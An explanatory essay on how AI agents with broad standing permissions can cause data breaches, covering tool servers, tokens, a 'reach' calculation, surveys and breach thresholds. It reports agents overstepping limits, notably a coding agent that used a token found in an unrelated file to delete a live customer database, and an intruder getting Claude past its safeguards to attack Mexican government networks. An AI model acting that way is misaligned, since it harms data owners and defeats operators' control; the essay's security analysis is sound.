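# Catastrophic data breaches caused by AI agents with system-level permissions

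## How AI agents are connected to data

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent can search a mailbox, query a database or send a message itself. Operators (the people and companies that deploy agents) now give them standing access to mail systems, customer databases, cloud accounts and whole computers. A data breach exposes data to someone not entitled to it. The worry is that a single failure in an agent with this much access could expose a great deal of data at once. The failure might start with text from an outsider that the agent follows as an instruction (prompt injection), a stolen key, or a mistake by the agent.

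How common agents are at work depends a good deal on who answers the survey. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. But nearly nine in ten respondents also reported regular use of some kind of AI, while the US Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that only 18% of American firms used AI in any business function around the turn of the year, or 32% weighted by employment. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents were top executives, and the Census figure includes many tiny firms, so the 40% is best read as a figure for large companies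 that are fairly keen on AI. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reported that a Stack Overflow poll of 1,100 developers and other technical professionals showed a sharp rise in agent use over the year, though most organisations still limited what agents could do alone.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send an email. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness or runtime, does those things on the model's request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

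1. The harness assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The harness runs the tool and appends the output to the text.
4. It sends the whole text, now longer, to the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

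In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks a model to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, followed by an edit and a second test run, and reports that the tests pass. Larger jobs chain together dozens of requests. A person doesn't have to start the loop each time. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer, also acts on incoming messages and on timers (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*).

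The model works from the text in its context window. Strictly, the term means the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that the model can handle in one call, input and output together, but people also use it for the text itself. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool inputs and tool outputs accumulate in the window from one turn to the next. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

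A document that the agent opened at the start of a session can still be in the model's context an hour later, even if the later steps don't need it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as most do, the agent also sends the document there. Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can sit in intermediate messages that the agent never shows the user. In all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined, trusted and untrusted material shared the same context, which is what prompt injection exploits.

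### Tools and tool servers

The model is given a description of each tool, with its name, a sentence about what it does and a list of its inputs. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and returns whatever the command prints. A shell is the typed interface to a computer, so this one tool lets an agent list folders, read files, start programs and contact other machines. A browser tool opens web pages, including pages behind a login if the browser is already logged in. Mail tools search, read and send email. A database tool submits a query, usually in SQL, and returns the matching rows. The shell is by far the broadest of these tools because most of what a person can do on a computer can also be done with typed commands.

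The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format released in late 2024, removes most of the work of connecting each agent to each service separately. A developer writes one small program, called a tool server, that offers a service's functions as tools, and any agent that supports MCP can call them. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so this figure indicates how widely programmers have built MCP into their software, not how many agents are running.

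In MCP's terms, the application that runs the agent is the host. It starts one client for each tool server, and the client carries messages between the host and that server. A call can be as short as the project's sample request, which passes the word "otters" to a tool called "search". According to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026), an introduction for programmers, agents choose which of the configured servers to use for a given request.

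The design rules of the Model Context Protocol keep servers apart. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to see into other servers or read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This protects the database server from the mail server, but the model's context window holds the results of both, and the model can copy text from one into a call to the other. Without this ability, an agent would be of little use for office work, where most tasks consist of moving information from one system to another.

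Plug-ins package tools for installation. OpenClaw's version, called a skill, is mainly a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, though it can also include its own programs. Pirch and colleagues counted more than a million skills on marketplaces as of May 2026. They stress that a skill does not fix a sequence of actions. The model chooses tool calls as it works, so the same skill can lead to different calls on different runs.

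### How an agent proves who it is

A service that holds private data requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may act. The harness or the tool server normally attaches the credential to the request, so the model does not need to handle it.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent works under the user's own login. A program started on a laptop can open any file the user can, and a tool that drives a logged-in browser continues the user's session. The service often cannot distinguish the agent from the user. A company can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own permissions. A service may issue an API key, a long random string that lets programs use an account, and anyone who presents the key gets the access it carries.

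An OAuth token is more selective. It lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, within stated limits called scopes. Reading mail might be one scope and sending mail another. To obtain a token, the agent's software sends the user to an authorization server, which for a mailbox would be the mail provider's login page. The user enters a password, confirms with a second factor such as a code on a phone, and approves the list of scopes. The authorization server then issues a token, which the agent's software stores and attaches to every request. According to the automation company Latenode, an MCP tool server validates the token each time before it lets any tool run. The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action, but does not require the password.

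A long-lived token works without a password or a second factor because the service checks those at login and the token is evidence that the login took place. Similarly, a hotel checks a guest's passport once at reception, and after that anyone holding the key card can open the door. Someone who copies a token can usually use it from another computer, although some services tie their tokens to one machine. Many access tokens expire within hours, but the software often also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones without the user present. Changing the password does not necessarily cancel any of these tokens.

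One practical reason for this is that nobody is there to type in a code when an agent runs overnight. According to a guide by the software company Augment Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command that generates a long-lived OAuth token for automated software builds.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical connection: a user, a host, clients, tool servers, authorization servers and, behind them, the databases and internal services that hold the data, sometimes in different organisations. The user's consent covers the link they can see, but a tool server may well reach the database behind it with its own credential, which can allow more access than the user approved. Some connections may have no check at all, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) left authorization optional for implementers.

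OpenClaw keeps the agent's credentials in a configuration file. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported a warning from the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that this file contains every credential the agent uses, including API keys, bot tokens and OAuth secrets, and that anyone who obtained it could impersonate the operator to their contacts. Other designs are more careful, such as NemoClaw, an Nvidia wrapper that runs an agent inside a protected environment and stores credentials where the agent cannot directly access them.

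A sandbox, a common safeguard on agents' tools, restricts a program to the files and network addresses that the operator allows. It may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

An approval prompt stops the loop before a tool runs so that a person can allow or refuse the call. In Anthropic's software, the operator can require approval for everything, approve chosen tools in advance, or switch off nearly all prompts. The company recommends the last setting only for isolated environments. People tire of prompts and start to click yes, a problem that Pirch and colleagues call approval fatigue. The same problem occurs with app permissions on phones.

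### One request, step by step

Suppose a small wholesaler has an agent with two tools, nobody attacks the system, and the agent makes no mistakes. The database tool uses a login for the firm's whole accounting database, and the mail tool uses an OAuth token with scopes for reading and sending. The office manager asks the agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and email the customers. There are fourteen such invoices, each to a different customer.

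| Step | What the agent can read | What the step needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness assembles the context | The request, standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes saved from earlier sessions | The request and the descriptions of the two tools |
| 2. The model asks the database tool which tables exist | The names and columns of all tables, including payroll and supplier bank details | The layout of the invoice and customer tables |
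| 3. The model writes a query, and the database returns the unpaid invoices | Every row of every table that the login covers | Fourteen rows: invoice number, amount, due date, customer name, email address |
| 4. The model searches the mailbox for earlier reminders | All mail in the account, attachments included | At most the correspondence with fourteen customers, and arguably nothing |
| 5. The mail tool sends fourteen messages | Database and mailbox as before, plus everything already in the context | Nothing new |
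| 6. The model reports that the reminders have gone out | The same | Fourteen confirmations of sending |

The agent can access both the database and the mailbox from the moment the request arrives, although the table introduces each one at the step where the task calls for it. The operator attached the credentials to the tools during setup, and nothing in the loop limits them to what the current step needs.

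How much of the readable data enters the context window depends on the calls the model writes. In step 3, it might request five columns, or it might as easily request all of them, which is shorter to write. The longer result would also include the customers' phone numbers, credit limits and whatever the sales staff had typed into the notes field. The reminders would look the same either way, but the extra columns would still be in the context during step 5, when the agent sends text out of the company, and they would go to the model's provider with every further call.

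An approval prompt before step 5 would show the office manager fourteen drafts, but only after the agent had done all the reading. The firm could also have restricted the tools from the start, with a database login limited to two tables and a mail token with only the sending scope. The agent would still have sent the same fourteen reminders, but without looking through old correspondence in step 4.

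## What system-level permission is and how far it reaches

The wholesaler's agent could read years of old correspondence because its mail token covered the whole account, although the task required mail with fourteen customers at most. System-level permission is access of this kind, which covers a whole machine, account or organisation and not only the items a task needs. Access to a whole mailbox or company is system-level even if the task involves only fourteen invoices, whereas access limited to those invoices is not.

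### Four kinds of system-level permission

The four kinds differ mainly in whose data a single failure can expose.

- Control of a whole machine. An agent with a shell on someone's laptop can read whatever that person can read there, including downloaded customer lists, saved browser sessions and any keys left in configuration files. With administrator ("root") rights, it can also read the files of the machine's other users.
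- Full access to one person's accounts. The agent may run anywhere, but it holds tokens for the person's mail, calendar, file storage and chat. Much of this data concerns other people, since nearly every message has another party.
- Organisation-wide access. The agent works under an administrator's login or a service account that opens the records of all staff or all customers.
- An integration platform's access to many customers. Such a platform stores credentials for many customers so that their agents can use other applications. Each customer may have granted little, but the whole store opens data at hundreds of organisations, which makes it attractive to token thieves.

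The kinds overlap. A laptop usually holds tokens for its owner's accounts, so control of the machine tends to bring the accounts with it.

A harder case is an agent that can read everything in a company's file store but can't change or delete anything. Read-only access protects well against sabotage, but a breach requires only reading, so this agent has system-level permission. It can expose data even without a mail tool, because anyone who can question it may get answers from files they have no right to see.

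A backup agent has to copy every file, so its access doesn't exceed its task. It still has system-level permission, because the term is defined by access to the machine, and a failure would expose the same files whether or not the task required them. An agent with root control of a new virtual machine that contains one spreadsheet and no keys also has system-level permission, although almost nothing could leak from it.

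Conversely, an agent without system-level permission can still have access to a lot of data. Suppose an agent has narrow grants in ten systems, which let it read one calendar, one folder, one table of orders and so on. No grant covers a whole account or organisation, so the agent does not have system-level permission, and an auditor checking each grant would probably pass it. But the table of orders may list every customer the firm has. System-level permission describes the form of the access, so the amount of data an agent can reach has to be measured separately.

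### Ambient authority

Agents tend to get access in bulk because ordinary programs do. On most desktop computers, a program can use any access its user has. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because the program doesn't need separate permission for each file it opens. The alternative is to grant access item by item. For example, a phone's photo picker gives an app only the picture the user taps.

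Ambient authority was tolerable for ordinary programs because developers decided in advance what those programs would do. A word processor can read its user's tax return, but it has no code to search for one. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text it has just read, so at any step it may use access it has never needed before.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes shared file systems at supercomputing centres, which typically organise data by user rather than by project. If a researcher has access to projects A, B and C and starts an agent to work on A, the agent can read the data of all three.

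Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a small experiment on whether a model uses such surplus access. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had five tools, including a shell and separate tools for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, it used the shell for work that needed only the file tools. In all ten runs of another scenario, it accessed secrets in environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from whatever started it. Ten runs is a very small sample. The second scenario also involved untrusted commands, so its result is a poor guide to normal work. The first result is more informative because nothing in the task required the shell.

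An agent that runs under its user's login has at most the user's rights, but a company-wide agent can have more. Goel describes one that helps a company's developers and has a credential that opens all the company's source code. A developer without access to a project can ask the agent to summarise it, and the agent fetches the code with its own credential. The access check works as designed, but it checks the agent's credential and not the developer's rights. An intruder who takes over a junior employee's account can get the code in the same way.

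Sometimes the user can take over the agent's credential directly. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found two ways to do this in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running AI systems. Default settings let users with few rights take on the roles of service agents, which had more rights. Service agents are accounts that Google Cloud creates and manages so that its services can work.

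A sandbox may not prevent an agent from gaining access in this way. In another of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent runs in a restricted container but can start the company's build pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline holds production credentials, so the agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it with access the agent was never given.

Permissions also add up across separate approvals. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, note that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that was never itself approved. Suppose the personnel department lets an agent read calendars to arrange interviews, IT lets it read the staff directory, and finance lets it read travel bookings. Each request is reasonable on its own, but with all three permissions the agent can work out which employees are applying for jobs elsewhere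 in the company and who flies to the same clinic every month. Each department assessed only its own system, and probably nobody was responsible for assessing the combined access.

### Reach

An agent's reach is all the data it can read with its own credentials and any others it can find along the way. These may include passwords and keys that people leave in emails, documents and program files.

For a set of credentials C, let D(C) be all the data that those credentials open. For a body of data X, let K(X) be all the working credentials that X contains. The calculation starts with C₀, the credentials that the operator gave the agent, and then repeats one step:

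Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ K(D(Cₙ))

In each round, the agent uses all the credentials it has so far to open everything they open, and adds any credentials it finds there. Because there are finitely many credentials and the set never shrinks, a round eventually adds nothing. The agent's reach is the data that the final set opens. The order in which the agent looks doesn't affect the result.

D(C) can be larger than the sum of what each credential opens alone. For example, a password may be useless without a code the service emails, which an agent with access to the mailbox can read. Many services also email a reset link when someone claims to have forgotten a password. The calculation should therefore include credentials the agent could cause a service to send, as well as those it can already find.

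In a hypothetical example, a sales manager at an online retailer connects an agent to one mailbox with a read-only token. The agent runs on the manager's laptop and can also run shell commands.

| Round | New credential and where it was | What it opens | Customers whose data the agent can read, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mail token, from the operator | 60,000 messages | 3,000 |
| 1 | Password for a shared drive, in a two-year-old welcome email | 25,000 documents, including old customer lists | 40,000 |
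| 2 | Database login, in the settings of a reporting script on the drive | The customer database | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | Key for a newsletter service, in a table of the database | A mailing list of 500,000 people, all already in the database | 2,000,000 |
| 4 | None | Nothing new | 2,000,000 |

The manager approved access for mailing about 3,000 customers, but the agent can reach more than 600 times that many. The customer count stops growing after round 2, but the calculation has to continue through round 3 because the newsletter service could have contained another key.

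Breaking one link can greatly reduce the agent's reach. If someone had changed the drive password after sending the welcome email, the reach would have stayed at 3,000 customers. If the database accepted logins only from the office network, an agent running in an outside cloud would reach 40,000 customers, but one on a laptop in the office would still reach two million.

The agent's reach also depends on having a shell. An agent with only a mail-reading tool could see the drive password but would have nowhere to enter it, so its own reach would end at the mailbox. However, an outsider who obtained the password from the agent could use it. When estimating how bad a breach could get, it is therefore safer to assume that someone can use every credential the agent can read.

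Reach is an upper limit on what an agent could access, and an agent that does its job properly might go for years without opening the welcome email. Still, few operators could state that limit for their own agents, since it depends on what is in old messages and forgotten scripts that nobody looked at when approving the token.

### The default permissions in Vertex AI

Some of an agent's access may come from settings that the operator never chose. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration on Vertex AI, separate from Shparaga and Hasson's. Agents on the platform's Agent Engine use a service account that Google sets up for each product in each project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources). The researchers used a deployed agent to take this account's credentials.

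By default, the account could list the project's storage buckets, which hold files, and read those files. According to Security MEA, this amounted to unrestricted read access to all the Cloud Storage data in the customer's project. A company that deployed an agent to answer questions about a product manual could have unintentionally given it access to every contract and customer export in the same project.

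The stolen credentials also gave the researchers access to Google's own restricted software repositories, from which they downloaded software images. The researchers found the repositories' locations in logs and needed no further permissions to open them.

Researchers exploited excessive default permissions in Google Cloud's Vertex AI agents. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, classifies this as an incident that led to harm, but its explanation is AI-generated and names no affected customer. Because the exploit was the work of researchers, it is better evidence of how vendors set permissions than of how often data leaks. Google updated its documentation and issued guidance, which helps operators if they read it.

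### Whittaker's argument about the operating system

An agent that controls a whole machine can also reach data that an app was built to protect. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that agents inside the operating system defeat such protection. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message can't read it. But the message has to be readable on those two devices.

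Signal has no root access to a phone or computer, so it can keep promises about its own app only if the operating system doesn't access the app's contents. Whittaker argues that a useful agent has to access them. In an example from a UN summit, reported in Computer Weekly's *AI for Good*, an agent that books a restaurant needs the browser to find a table, and the user's contacts and messages to invite friends. An agent built into the operating system can read those messages before encryption or after decryption. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that this access "really nullifies our reason for being".

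In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the hacker conference 39C3, Tiwari and Whittaker apply the argument to Recall, a Microsoft feature that keeps a visual record of what a user does on a Windows computer. The record puts private messages, bank details and health data in one place, so a single break-in exposes them all. Signal resorted to a copyright-protection feature to keep its messages out of the record, a workaround the speakers consider an unsustainable hack. Whittaker described encryption as mathematically sound but increasingly bypassed at Davos in January 2026, according to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*.

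The best reply starts from the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, which is that nobody except the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything about a message's content (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*). Recipients have always been free to show a message to others, and the operating system could always read the screen. On this view, software that processes messages on the recipient's own device, for the recipient alone, need not break the guarantee. Knodel and colleagues also accept processing elsewhere if no third party can see or use the content and the processing serves only that user's requests. They want such features off by default.

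Some companies have built limits on their own access to users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute sends encrypted data from the phone to locked-down servers, which are meant to erase it after answering. The cryptographer Matthew Green grants in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) that the system, now extended to Google's hardware, is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from seeing the data. Meta says its assistant can't read messages unless a user explicitly sends them to it, Nolan reports. This amounts to granting access one message at a time.

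Green nevertheless thinks that private processing leaves the larger problem unsolved. An assistant that only reads and summarises is safe but not very useful. Once it searches the web for a restaurant, it may pass along thirty facts about the guests, and once it reads incoming mail, strangers can try to steer it. A reader commenting on the essay disputes this for Siri, saying that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet. If so, they can't leak data through web searches, but an assistant that can send messages could still leak it that way.

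Whittaker is right about an agent with standing access to every app, because the privacy of messages then depends on the agent's behaviour, and the app can do little about that. But "defeats" is too strong for encryption in general. Encryption still protects against a break-in at the messaging company, where a thief might otherwise take everyone's messages at once. The new danger is on the devices, and a flaw in an agent that came with the operating system would affect a great many of them. The people at the other end of the conversation share the risk without being asked.

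Tiwari and Whittaker's own proposals suggest that the dispute is largely about defaults. They want developers to be able to mark an app as sensitive, so that agents can't access it unless the user allows it, and users to be able to control access app by app. An agent could work under those rules, but without some of the context that Apple and others advertise.

### How much companies let agents do

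Most figures on what companies permit come from security vendors, which have an interest in alarming results. The best-known recent survey came from Illumio, which sells tools for dividing networks into separate zones. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported its results for Help Net Security in October, and *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a larger survey in November. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) gives results from JumpCloud, which sells access management, and Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers security teams. The surveys' headline figures range from 14% to 70%.

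| Survey | Who answered | What they said about their AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio (Zorz) | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | It makes decisions and takes actions that would have required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | It can act on its own | Over half |
| JumpCloud (Krishna) | Organisations in the company's IT report for the third quarter of 2026 | It takes high-risk actions with no human in the loop | 26%, up from 11% six months earlier |
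| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, October to November 2025 | In security operations, it can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |

Much of the spread comes from how the surveys worded their questions. A company could truthfully give the answer that 70% gave in Illumio's survey because an agent now closes its routine support tickets. The shares were lower when Illumio named particular powers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 29% were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised and 26% with it granting or revoking access. These shares are close to JumpCloud's 26%, although being comfortable with something is not the same as doing it. In Darktrace's survey, conducted about a year earlier, 70% said that AI could act only with human approval. Executives in that survey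 were more likely than other staff to report high autonomy, at 18%, so results also depend on who answers.

Perhaps a quarter of the companies surveyed now let agents take serious actions alone, and the share appears to be rising. But an agent's permission to act is only loosely related to what it can access. An agent that needs approval before every change may still read the whole customer database without asking anyone.

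Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, asked about access more directly in a survey for Cequence Security, which sells security products for agents. According to TechInformed, the firm surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Of these, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than needed. Only 33% said that new agents received just the access required for their task, while 38% used broad standing access with periodic reviews. So at least 61% of the sample was confident but did not report limiting new agents to the access their task required. Some may have judged need by everything an agent might ever be asked to do, which would justify almost any access.

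Only 34% in the same survey said that their systems checked authorisation when an agent attempted an action. Delinea, another vendor of access controls, asked a different question and got a higher figure. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that 99.7% of the IT and security leaders surveyed had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% said that their systems checked access against the policy in real time. Both results suggest that a large share of companies have rules that their systems do not check in real time.

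Many companies also can't tell afterwards what an agent did. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey commissioned by the identity company Aembit, found that 68% could not clearly separate agents' activity from people's, as one would expect where agents work under their users' logins. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports a similar gap from a Palo Alto Networks survey, in which companies let agents change live systems but could not trace them or stop them quickly.

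In an Enterprise Management Associates survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Those acts could range from creating an unwanted calendar entry to copying a database. Illumio asked a more specific question, and 24% said that AI had accessed data it should not have. Neither figure counts breaches, since an agent can read too much without anyone outside the company seeing the data.

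According to Lagonsin, 69% of respondents in Illumio's survey thought restricting AI's access was more important than foreseeing every danger, but only a quarter named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He said companies plan to tighten the permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

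## What counts as a catastrophic breach caused by an agent

"Breach" covers several quite different events. News reports use "AI agent breach" both for incidents in which a company's own agent went wrong and for attacks in which a hacker used their own agent. Once the terms are defined, several of the best-known cases of 2026 no longer count as catastrophic breaches caused by an agent.

### Breach and exposure

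Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach. The European Commission's *Personal data breach* describes it as a breach of security that results in "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" someone's personal data. The definition therefore covers accidents and lost data as well as attacks and leaks.

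The Luxembourg government's guide *Personal data breach*, on Guichet.lu, sorts breaches by what happens to the data. In a confidentiality breach, someone sees data they shouldn't. In an availability breach, the data is destroyed or inaccessible, and in an integrity breach, it is altered. One event can be all three. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* adds that an event counts only if security has failed. If a company lets an agent read customers' letters without a legal basis, it breaks the law, but that alone is not a data breach.

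The danger here is exposure, meaning that data becomes readable by someone not entitled to it, whether or not anyone copies it. Unlike the GDPR definition of a breach, this one excludes deletion and alteration but includes trade secrets and passwords that aren't data about a person.

The most famous agent accident of 2026 shows the difference. On 24 April, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an API token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live customer database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said that a single call had deleted the database and its backups, and that some rental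 firms couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of the incident. The token was the broadest type Railway issues and gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called deleted the volume immediately and made the backups look unavailable. Railway still had copies and restored all the data. It also extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

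This would be a breach under the GDPR wording, since it involved accidental loss of customer records. But neither account mentions an outsider seeing any of the data, so it was not an exposure. It is still relevant to the risk of exposure because the agent had picked up a credential that nobody gave it for the task, which is one round of the reach calculation. The credential was an account-wide token, so the agent could probably have copied the records instead of deleting them. Backups would not have helped then, because restoring data doesn't make it secret again.

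Accidental deletions seem to be more common than accidental exposures. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and found 188 in which an AI system did damage with no attacker involved. They list 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets. Their counts are inconsistent (the main categories add up to 218, not 188, and a chart shows 69 deletions), but reported deletions clearly outnumber exposures by about three to one. The true ratio is probably lower, because people notice a missing database within minutes, while an exposure can go unnoticed for months.

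### How large is catastrophic

The GDPR definition has no minimum size. One letter to the wrong patient can qualify. For a breach to be catastrophic, four things seem to matter:

- The number of people whose data became readable. Records and accounts are poor substitutes, because one person can have several.
- The sensitivity of the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, lists identity theft, fraud, discrimination and financial loss among the possible harms in the EDPB's *Personal data breaches*. A work telephone number rarely leads to any of these, but a diagnosis can.
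- The number of organisations that lose data through the same failure. If one stolen set of tokens opens a thousand companies, each of them has to investigate, and none of them can fix the cause.
- Whether the harm can be undone. People can change a password in a minute and replace a bank card in a week. A medical history or a fingerprint stays the same for life. If logs show that nobody opened the exposed data, even a medical file may do no lasting harm.

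The threshold for a catastrophic breach should be well above what happens in an ordinary year, and one million people affected would be far too low. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received one notification in December 2025 that put the number of people affected at about 24.2 million. Over the whole of 2025, organisations reported that they had notified or would notify people about a breach some 209 million times, up from 97 million in 2024 (AEPD, 2026). That is more than four notices for each of Spain's roughly 49 million inhabitants, although some recipients live abroad.

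The sensitivity of the data doesn't by itself identify the worst breaches either. Of the 788 notifications that the AEPD received in March 2026, 365 involved the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health data, but only four reported very high severity for the people affected. The breached organisations rated the severity themselves, so the ratings may be too low.

The largest conventional breaches show how large a breach can get. Yahoo announced in 2017 that a theft four years earlier had affected all three billion of its accounts. The US Office of Personnel Management said in 2015 that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, reported to the US health department that a 2024 attack had affected about 192.7 million people.

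With these in mind, a reasonable proposal is to call a breach catastrophic if one failure exposes any of the following:

- data more private than contact details on at least 100 million people
- data that can't be changed, such as medical or biometric records, on at least 10 million people
- confidential data from at least 1,000 organisations

| Breach | Size | Kind of data | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
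| Yahoo | 3 billion accounts | Names, dates of birth, scrambled passwords | Yes, by numbers alone |
| Office of Personnel Management | 21.5 million people | Life histories, identity numbers, some fingerprints | Yes, because the data is permanent |
| Change Healthcare | About 192.7 million people | Medical and insurance records | Yes, on both counts |
| Largest Spanish notification of December 2025 | About 24.2 million people | Varies with the case | Only if the data was permanent |

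The cut-offs are round numbers, and a leak of nine million medical histories would still be serious despite falling below the threshold. The threshold for organisations is the least reliable, since official notices usually give the number of people affected. Still, the thresholds make claims about agents easier to test. The sales manager's agent in the earlier example could access two million customers' records. If it exposed them all, the retailer might not survive, but the breach wouldn't be catastrophic by this definition. To cause a catastrophic breach, a single agent would need to work for a very large institution or for an integration platform with many customers.

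### The agent's part in the breach

An agent can be involved in an exposure in four ways, and they differ in whose access opens the data.

| What happens | Whose access opens the data | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider manipulates the victim's agent, for example with instructions hidden in an email | The agent's | Less access for the agent, or limits on what it can send |
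| An outsider compromises a tool the agent uses or steals credentials stored for it | The agent's, often without the agent running at all | Narrower credentials that expire sooner |
| The victim's agent exposes data by mistake, with no attacker | The agent's | Less access, or a check before anything is published |
| An intruder uses an agent of their own to break in | Whatever the intruder can steal or force open | Ordinary security: repaired software, second factors, monitoring |

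The incidents involving Salesloft Drift, a sales chatbot, and Composio, an integration platform, were cases of compromised tools or stolen credentials. The exposures at Meta and at WorkOS, which sells login software, involved no attacker.

A useful test of whether an agent caused a breach is whether the data would have stayed private if the agent had never had its access. The involvement of an AI product is not enough. Halamish and Tokarev count the exposure of 3.7 million customer records by a Sears chatbot among their agent incidents, but they also describe the source as a publicly accessible database or interface. If that description is right, the chatbot helped create the records, but a badly configured data store exposed them. It would have exposed transcripts typed by human staff in the same way, so the Sears case probably fails the test.

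Attacker-run agents fail this test because the victim never gave them access. A hospital that has never deployed an agent can still be attacked by one. Cutting the permissions of its own agents would not restrict the intruder's agent, though it might remove some credentials that the intruder could steal. How often such attacks happen depends on which models criminals can get, how well those models refuse harmful requests, and the usual weaknesses in the victim's systems. A rise in attacks by agents is therefore a good reason to worry about data in general, but poor evidence that standing access for a company's own agents is dangerous.

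Some breaches will fit more than one category. If an intruder's agent breaks into a company and steals the token of the company's mail agent, the token determines how much mail the intruder can read. It makes sense to count that exposure under stolen credentials and record the intruder's agent as the method.

### The Mexican government intrusions

The largest claimed theft with an AI agent falls outside this boundary. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, published research on an intruder who had used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies. *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports Gambit's claim that the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

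The intruder claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find security flaws, but Claude at first objected to instructions about deleting logs. The intruder then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the model's safeguards. According to Gambit, Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, and the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Gambit also says the intruder consulted ChatGPT on how to move through the networks, but OpenAI says its tools refused.

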